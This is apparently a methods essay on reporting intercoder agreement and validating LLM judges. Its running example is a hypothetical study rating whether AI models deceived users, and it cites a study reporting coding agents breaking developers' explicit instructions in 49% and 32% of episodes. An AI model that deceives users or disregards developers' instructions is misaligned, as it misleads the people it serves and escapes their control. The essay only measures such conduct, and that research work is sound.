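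In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question whether every item has a single correct label for a judge to match. Coders who consider two labels reasonable normally still have to choose one, and their choice then depends partly on habit, such as choosing the more serious label when in doubt. A judge with a different habit may disagree with the coders even when it and they consider the same labels reasonable.

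Suppose coders A and B would accept either label for 20 of the transcripts but always choose "deceived" when they must pick one. One judge would also accept either label but chooses "did not deceive" when it must pick one. Another accepts only "deceived" for each of the 20. Against the coders' single labels, the first judge scores 0 out of 20 and the second scores 20. If the coders and judges instead list every label they accept, the first judge scores 20 and the second scores 0.

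Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting such lists, which they call response sets. In their first experiment, on toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and the largest loss it reports is 31%. Both figures are worst cases, and the loss should be much smaller on a task with clear rules.

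Response sets also help to interpret resolved labels. If A and B settle a contested transcript but both still consider the other label reasonable, the resolved label is a choice between two acceptable answers, and a judge that gives the other one has not necessarily made a mistake. Coders could record this by answering only one extra question during the discussion.

### Scores on contested and uncontested items

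Even without response sets, researchers can report a judge's score separately for the items their coders contested and those they did not. Two judges with the same overall score may have quite different weaknesses:

| Transcripts | First judge matches | Second judge matches |
|---|---|---|
| 170 uncontested | 158 (93%) | 166 (98%) |
| 30 contested | 18 (60%) | 10 (33%) |
| All 200 | 176 (88%) | 176 (88%) |

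When a judge misses an uncontested item, two people have separately rejected the label it gave, which is good evidence of an error. A miss on a contested yes/no item means only that the judge matched one coder's original label. The first judge's 12 uncontested misses are therefore the ones to read first. Its 60% agreement with the resolved labels on contested transcripts has a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%, so it may be doing no better than a coin toss on them.

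The second judge is nearly perfect where the coders agreed, but it matches the overruled coder's label on 20 of the 30 contested transcripts. Random guessing would do that badly or worse only about 5% of the time. The judge may be following a rule that A and B rejected in their discussion, for example that a vague summary never counts as deception. If so, the researchers can state the right rule in the prompt and test the judge on new transcripts.

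The 82% in the coding-agent study is consistent with either pattern. The judge could have matched every uncontested label and 18% of the contested ones, or 77% of the uncontested labels and all the contested ones. Tang and colleagues released their validation labels, so others can calculate the split if the files include each coder's labels from before the discussion.

### How the judge's errors reach the full dataset

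In the sample, the first judge missed 8 of the 46 transcripts with the resolved label "deceived" and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 154. It therefore labelled 54 transcripts "deceived", a rate of 27%, compared with 23% under the resolved labels. If the researchers give it another 10,000 transcripts and the same proportions hold, it will flag about 2,700, and about 800 of those flags will be false by the coders' standard.

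The large number of transcripts makes the error harder to notice. With 10,000 transcripts, the usual 95% interval around 27% extends less than one percentage point either way, so it excludes the 23% that the coders would have found.

The simplest correction, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error in the sample, here four points. The corrected rate is 23%, but its margin is about 5 points either way because the correction depends on 200 transcripts. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points, so the 10,000 extra labels add little precision, though a more accurate judge would add more. Like Lee and colleagues' correction, this one would not remove any bias in how A and B resolved their disagreements.

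Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some episodes are probably mislabeled, but argue that isolated errors are unlikely to drive their main findings, which concern overall patterns. Their argument is reasonable when errors in opposite directions cancel. If the precision and recall of Cemri's judge hold for the full dataset, it would mark about 92% as many failures as people would (recall of 0.77 divided by precision of 0.83). Its total would therefore be close, even though many individual marks would be wrong. The rate of a single failure type could still be far off.

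The severity labels in the coding-agent study are a greater concern. One of the paper's main results is the judge's finding that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, but the judge matched the coders on severity in only 64% of the sample. The coders could have chosen "effort or trust" only in episodes where they agreed with the judge (at most 64%) or where the judge chose another label (about 9.5%). By the coders' labels, the share is therefore at most about 74%, or 83% if the judge's accuracy is at the top of its interval (73%).

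The remaining episodes did not necessarily involve serious damage. The coders may have decided that many of them caused no harm, or that the log did not show whether they caused any. The full table of the judge's severity labels against the resolved ones would show how the coders labeled these episodes.

Comparisons between groups can also be wrong if the judge is less accurate for one of them. The judge marked agents as breaking a developer's explicit instructions in 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of code-editor episodes. It matched the coders on what went wrong 84% of the time, so its errors would have to fall mostly in one setting and one direction to produce the whole gap. Smaller differences between the settings require checking the judge separately in each. The original sample of 100 would be too small for this, because with 50 episodes per setting, an accuracy of 84% would have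 a margin of error of about 10 points.

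## What a complete report of coded data contains

Some information that readers need about coded data can't be recovered after the coding is finished. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, describe a student who brought a finished dataset to their statistics service in Denmark. Two raters had examined 2,625 stains in tissue from coronary arteries, and a third had rated matching images from a scanner inside the vessels. The third rater's results differed systematically from the others, but nobody else had used the scanner, so it was impossible to tell whether the rater or the method caused the difference. The 2,625 stains also came from only three patients. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody published the agreement analysis. They advise researchers to plan such an analysis before collecting data.

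### The order of work

For a study that resolves its disagreements, the following order preserves what a reader will need:

1. The coders calibrate on items that will stay out of the reliability sample.
2. The researchers freeze the codebook and keep a dated copy.
3. They draw the items for the main round at random from the material they want to describe.
4. Each coder labels the items alone.
5. The researchers save a locked copy of these labels before anyone compares them.
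6. They compute agreement from the locked copy.
7. The coders discuss the contested items.
8. They log every changed label with the reason for the change.
9. The researchers analyse the resolved labels and check whether the main results hold under other resolutions.
10. They release both sets of labels, the codebook and the log.

It is easy to forget to keep a locked copy of the labels from before the discussion. If coders edit a shared spreadsheet as they talk, each revised label overwrites the original, and nobody can later calculate how well the coders agreed before they talked.

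Even a frozen codebook will have gaps. A coder who finds one during the main round should choose the best available label, write down the problem and carry on alone. If the coders stop to ask each other, their later labels are no longer independent.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen followed much of this order in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026). They sorted 1,593 AI agent failures from research papers and the software site GitHub into 65 types. Kappa in a pilot round was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they refined the codebook and froze it before the main coding. One person and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then labelled the records. Before resolving disagreements, the researchers obtained a kappa for the type of failure of 0.72 in the research papers and 0.81 on GitHub.

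The paper calls these figures "human–LLM agreement" and states that they are not reliability between people. This is good practice, because a reader who saw only "κ = 0.81" would assume two human coders. A second person later practised on separate records, then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of the failures from research papers without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 for the GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from research papers.

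The GitHub figure, 0.65, is clearly lower than the 0.81 between the first person and the model. With the published frequencies of the failure types, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.73, so the choice of 150 records probably doesn't explain the gap. The second person may have known the codebook less well. Language models also suggested candidate labels during the coding, and if the first person saw those suggestions before choosing, the 0.81 partly reflects their influence. A complete report would describe what was on the coder's screen.

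### Which figure describes which labels

Studies analyse different kinds of label, and each kind needs its own measure:

| Labels in the analysis | What to report |
|---|---|
| One coder's label for each item | Agreement between coders who labelled separately |
| The average of several coders' ratings | The reliability of that average |
| Labels settled by discussion | Agreement between the resolved labels of two separate teams |
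| An automated judge's labels | The judge's match with resolved human labels, beside a new coder's match with the same labels |

Averages need their own figure because some of the coders' individual errors cancel. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between items. If r is the reliability of one coder's ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k coders:

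R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose three coders rate how harmful each deception was on a seven-point scale, and the reliability of a single coder's ratings is 0.60. The reliability of their average is

R = (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 1.80 / 2.20 ≈ 0.82

The formula assumes that the coders are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. If they share a misunderstanding of the scale, averaging their scores will not remove the error it causes.

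Both figures are correct, but 0.82 applies if the study analyses the averages, and 0.60 applies if most transcripts have only one rating. Hallgren makes this distinction and suggests reporting both when the average is much more reliable than a single rating. In his worked example, the average of three raters' empathy scores has a reliability of 0.96, which the formula converts to 0.89 for one rater. The gap can be much larger. Five coders whose individual reliability is only 0.44 produce an average with a reliability of about 0.80.

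Few projects can have a second team check every label settled by discussion, but checking a sample still helps. Coders C and D could label and discuss a random 50 of the 200 deception transcripts. If their resolved labels matched A and B's on 45, agreement would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. Without a second team, the researchers should still report the agreement from before the discussion and say that it describes the coders' original labels.

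### When only some items have two coders

In many studies, two people label a fraction of the items and one person labels the rest. Hallgren considers this reasonable when coding is expensive, because agreement on the shared items can represent agreement on the full sample. This holds only if the shared items are chosen at random and the coder treats them like any others. It therefore helps to scatter them throughout the coding period and not tell the coder which they are.

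Suppose the deception study had 1,000 transcripts. A labels all of them, B labels a random 200, and they discuss the 30 on which they differ. The kappa of 0.57 is an estimate of how reliable A's labels are on the other 800, but the discussion could improve only the labels on those 200. If the coders kept A's label on 20 of the 30 contested transcripts, the discussion changed 10 of A's 200 labels. At that rate, it would have changed about 40 of the other 800, which remain as A first labeled them. "We resolved all disagreements by discussion" would be true, but readers would think every label had been checked.

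*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair visual software, gives the numbers needed for this kind of estimate. Two reviewers labelled the same 32 agent runs and disagreed on 110 fields. Adjudication changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels, or about one for every two runs. It would probably change labels at a similar rate in the runs that only the first reviewer labelled.

If A and B divided the remaining 800 transcripts, they would have to do so at random, because A labels 25% of transcripts "deceived" and B labels 20%. If A coded all of model X's transcripts and B coded all of model Y's, X would appear five percentage points more deceptive even if the two models behaved identically.

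The number of double-coded items matters more than the percentage of the dataset they make up. With 20 double-coded transcripts and the same proportions as in the deception table, the usual 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.12 to the maximum of 1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 400 transcripts. Readers therefore learn little from "We double-coded 10% of the data" unless they also know how many items that was.

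McDonald and colleagues used this design to screen 650 conference papers. Their coders agreed on all of the first 30 papers and disagreed on seven of the next 70, so a second coder would have disagreed on roughly 40 to 55 of the 550 papers that only one person coded. But none of the seven disagreements was between including a paper and excluding it outright. Most were between two categories that both kept the paper out of the review, so using one coder for the other papers probably did little harm to the results.

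### Coders, items and categories

A report should say who the coders were, how they were trained and what they already knew. The second reviewer for *CUA-SWE* had seen earlier summaries of the results and some of the calibration examples, but not the first reviewer's new labels. Because the report discloses this, a sceptical reader who thinks it raised agreement can take it into account. In the deception study, readers would want to know whether A and B could tell which model had produced a transcript.

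Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the items. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) started with 500 failed runs of AI coding agents and kept 102 for a benchmark on finding the first decisive error. It dropped 262 because more than one software test had failed, which can make it hard to identify a single first error. The kappa of 0.78 for the location of the error therefore applies to unusually clear failures. Readers can tell because the paper gives the count after each filter. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* raises the same concern about medical test sets that include only high-quality cases.

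A coefficient can also be based on fewer items than the study contained. Moll and colleagues report separate kappas between two oncologists for three levels of question about myeloma patients (0.69, 0.60 and 0.57), with the number of questions behind each. These numbers add up to 443, but the study had 500 questions, probably because one or both oncologists didn't answer the other 57. The oncologists agreed on about 76% of the 443 but only 65% of all 500, so how a study treats missing answers affects the agreement it reports.

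Agreement should be reported for each category as well as overall. For a yes/no label, a simple measure is specific agreement, the share of all uses of a label that the other coder matched. A and B used "deceived" 50 + 40 = 90 times, and 60 of those uses were on transcripts where both chose it:

specific agreement = (2 × 30) / (50 + 40) ≈ 0.67

The 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.77. For "did not deceive" the figure is 280/310 ≈ 0.90, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.93. The coders were much less consistent in coding the behaviour being studied, which the overall 85% does not show.

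Agreement can vary greatly between categories. The *CUA-SWE* reviewers agreed on every run about whether the agent had obtained relevant information from the running program, but on only two of 32 runs about whether it had made a mistaken diagnosis. In fields like the second, many of the disagreements were between "not observed" and "unknown", which a clearer rule might have prevented. The researchers published the low figures and treated these labels as exploratory.

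Finally, a report should define an item and give the number of contested items. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of reasoning by language models, two of six annotators labeled each of 2,598 responses. Their labels matched at least 95% of the time on every yes/no question. Yet 819 responses, nearly a third, contained at least one disagreement, because each response had many labels and a single disputed step was enough. An adjudicator reviewed all 819, so the final data depended on that person far more than one would expect from the 95% agreement.

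### Saying when agreement was measured

Wang and colleagues measured agreement at the right time, but their wording makes this hard to see. They report the kappa between their two annotators "following Stage II", so a reader has to go back and find that in Stage I the experts wrote the guidelines together, in Stage II the two annotators labelled every run separately, and in Stage III they discussed their differences. The next sentence describes how the experts resolved "all remaining discrepancies", as if they had already resolved some. It would have been enough to write that the two annotators had a kappa of 0.78 before they discussed any of the runs.

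The paper also doesn't report how many runs were contested. A typical run had about 50 steps, so two coders would seldom choose the same step by chance, and a kappa of 0.78 therefore implies that they disagreed on about 22 of the 102 runs. A third expert labelled any run the two could not settle and then joined the discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Wang and colleagues separately checked 30 randomly chosen labels. They corrected the labelled step and let the agent continue, and it completed the task every time. This is evidence of validity, which kappa can't provide. The check doesn't show that the labelled step was the earliest decisive error, since correcting a later mistake can also let the agent complete the task.

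*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has a similar gap in its human comparison. It compares the second person's labels with "the original annotations" but doesn't specify whether those date from before or after adjudication. If they were the first person's labels before adjudication, the kappas measure agreement between two individuals. If they were the final labels, the kappas measure how well the second person matched labels that had already been adjudicated, and that figure is often higher.

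Surveys show that many papers leave out even more basic information. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers in social computing, 74 of which had people label new data. Of these, 34 (46%) did not report whether more than one person had labelled each item. Of the papers that used several labellers, 70% reported some measure of agreement. In *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Applied to Radiology Reports* (2021), 89 studies used at least two annotators, but only 56 reported agreement.

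These counts don't separate agreement before discussion from agreement after it. The coding guide for a follow-up survey, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), mentions a paper whose labellers discussed their differences without reporting how often they had agreed beforehand, and treats this as a borderline case of not reporting agreement. But on agreement, the survey recorded only whether a paper gave a figure, so its results can't show how many of the published figures came from independent labels.

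### Two accounts of the same study

Each column of this table is a methods paragraph about the 200 deception transcripts. Italics mark the sentences that differ.

| Misleading | Complete |
|---|---|
| Two of the authors labelled 200 transcripts, 100 from each model, as "deceived" or "did not deceive". | Two of the authors labelled 200 transcripts, 100 from each model, as "deceived" or "did not deceive". |
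| | *We drew the transcripts at random and labelled them separately. We both knew which model had produced each one.* |
| We had developed the codebook in practice rounds on other transcripts. | We had developed the codebook in practice rounds on other transcripts. |
| *Intercoder reliability was almost perfect (98.5% agreement, κ = 0.96).* | *Before any discussion, we agreed on 170 transcripts (85%; Cohen's κ = 0.57, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.71). Specific agreement was 0.67 for "deceived" and 0.90 for "did not deceive".* |
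| *Remaining disagreements were resolved.* | *We discussed the other 30 and settled 27, 15 of them as "deceived". A third coder, who saw both our labels, decided the last three, one as "deceived".* |
| The final labels give a deception rate of 25% for model X and 21% for model Y. | The final labels give a deception rate of 25% for model X and 21% for model Y. |
| *Model X therefore deceives its users more often.* | *This order depends on how we settled the disagreements. Y has the higher rate if we count only the transcripts we both first labelled "deceived" (16% against 14%), or all those that either of us did (31% against 29%).* |
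| | *We have released both sets of labels and the log of changes.* |

Every number in the misleading version is correct. The main fault is the word "reliability", which implies that the coders agreed on 98.5% of transcripts when working independently, although that figure was measured after discussion. An honest report could give the same figure as "after discussion, our labels matched on 197 of 200 transcripts".

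A complete report identifies who made each decision. The passive sentence "Remaining disagreements were resolved" leaves out the third coder who resolved them. McDonald and colleagues noticed this use of the passive voice in the papers they reviewed, and warn that it can obscure what the researchers did.

### What published guidance asks for

The best-known guidance in medicine is the 15-item Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011. At least one journal provides the items as a form, *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement*, on which authors enter the page where they covered each one. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods* reprints much of the list. Under GRRAS, authors should describe the raters' training and experience, explain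 how they chose the number of items, state whether the raters worked independently, and give a measure of uncertainty with each estimate.

The item on independence comes closest to covering when agreement was measured. GRRAS is mainly for studies of how well a measurement works, which often have no reason to resolve disagreements. It has no item on how many cases were contested, how coders settled them or how they affected later results. Authors who analyse resolved labels have to add this information themselves.

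Hallgren goes further on statistics, asking authors to name the exact version of the coefficient, to calculate it on the variable in the form they will analyse, and to discuss how unreliable labels could hide real effects. His own example shows that the raw labels matter too, because readers can use the 36 ratings he printed to check his results. For three coders rating 12 invented patients for depression, he reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and, from a different program, 0.56 for another variant. Cohen's formula applied to the printed ratings gives 0.56, so the 0.68 appears to be an error. Using 0.56 instead lowers the agreement from "substantial" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

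Hallgren's sample write-ups do not mention whether the coders discussed their ratings, although he defines reliability as agreement between independent ratings. McDonald and colleagues suggest that authors describe how they handled disagreements and what material provoked them, and that they set a target for agreement before the analysis begins. But they ask for less statistical detail than GRRAS or Hallgren. A study that reports percentages from resolved labels needs both the statistical detail and the account of how disagreements were handled.

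*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRRAS is being updated and will also align with COSMIN, a set of standards for health measurements. The review of methods that will inform the update excludes data on the reliability of automated systems. That is understandable for a guideline on health measurement, but the new version may offer little help to researchers who use a language model as one of their coders. They should at least report the model's version, its prompt, how many times they ran it and whether the human coders saw its output. Li and colleagues, for example, state that they took the majority label from three runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, so their kappas apply to the majority label, not to a single run.

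### When the independent labels are lost

Researchers sometimes find when they write up a study that they kept only the resolved labels. They should say so, and not calculate an agreement coefficient from labels that the coders had already discussed. Their other options depend on which records survive.

For two coders and a yes/no label, the final labels and a list of the contested items are almost enough to calculate agreement before discussion. Suppose A and B kept only their final labels and a list of the 30 transcripts they had disagreed on. The final labels contain 46 cases of deception, 16 of them on the list, so the coders must have agreed on "deceived" for the other 30, provided the discussion changed no labels they had agreed on. Each contested transcript had one label of each kind, so the original 400 labels included 2 × 30 + 30 = 90 uses of "deceived". These counts are enough to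 calculate Fleiss' kappa, which is 0.57, as before. Cohen's kappa also depends on which coder said "deceived" for each contested transcript, but here it must be between 0.57 and 0.58.

With more than two categories, researchers need the original labels for each contested item. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, took these labels from a log of disagreements. Thirty-two annotators had labeled 824 papers, with two annotators per paper. Where the log had no entry, the researchers assumed that both annotators had chosen the final label. This gave 89.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.87 for the main category.

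The method is reasonable, and stating the assumption lets readers judge the result. But any disagreement that an annotator settled quickly and forgot to log counts as a match, so the figure is probably an upper limit. Based on the log, the annotators disagreed over the main category about 84 times. If they had failed to log one in five of their disagreements, the true total would be 105, and agreement would be 87.3%.

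If there is no log, the researchers need new labels. A and B could separately label a fresh random sample of transcripts with the final codebook, but they would share what they learned from their discussions. A better choice is to have two new coders label a random sample of the original 200 without seeing the old labels. Their agreement would show how reliably people can apply the codebook. The researchers could then write: "We did not keep our labels from before discussion. Two coders who had not worked on the study later labelled 100 of the 200 transcripts separately, and we report their agreement instead."
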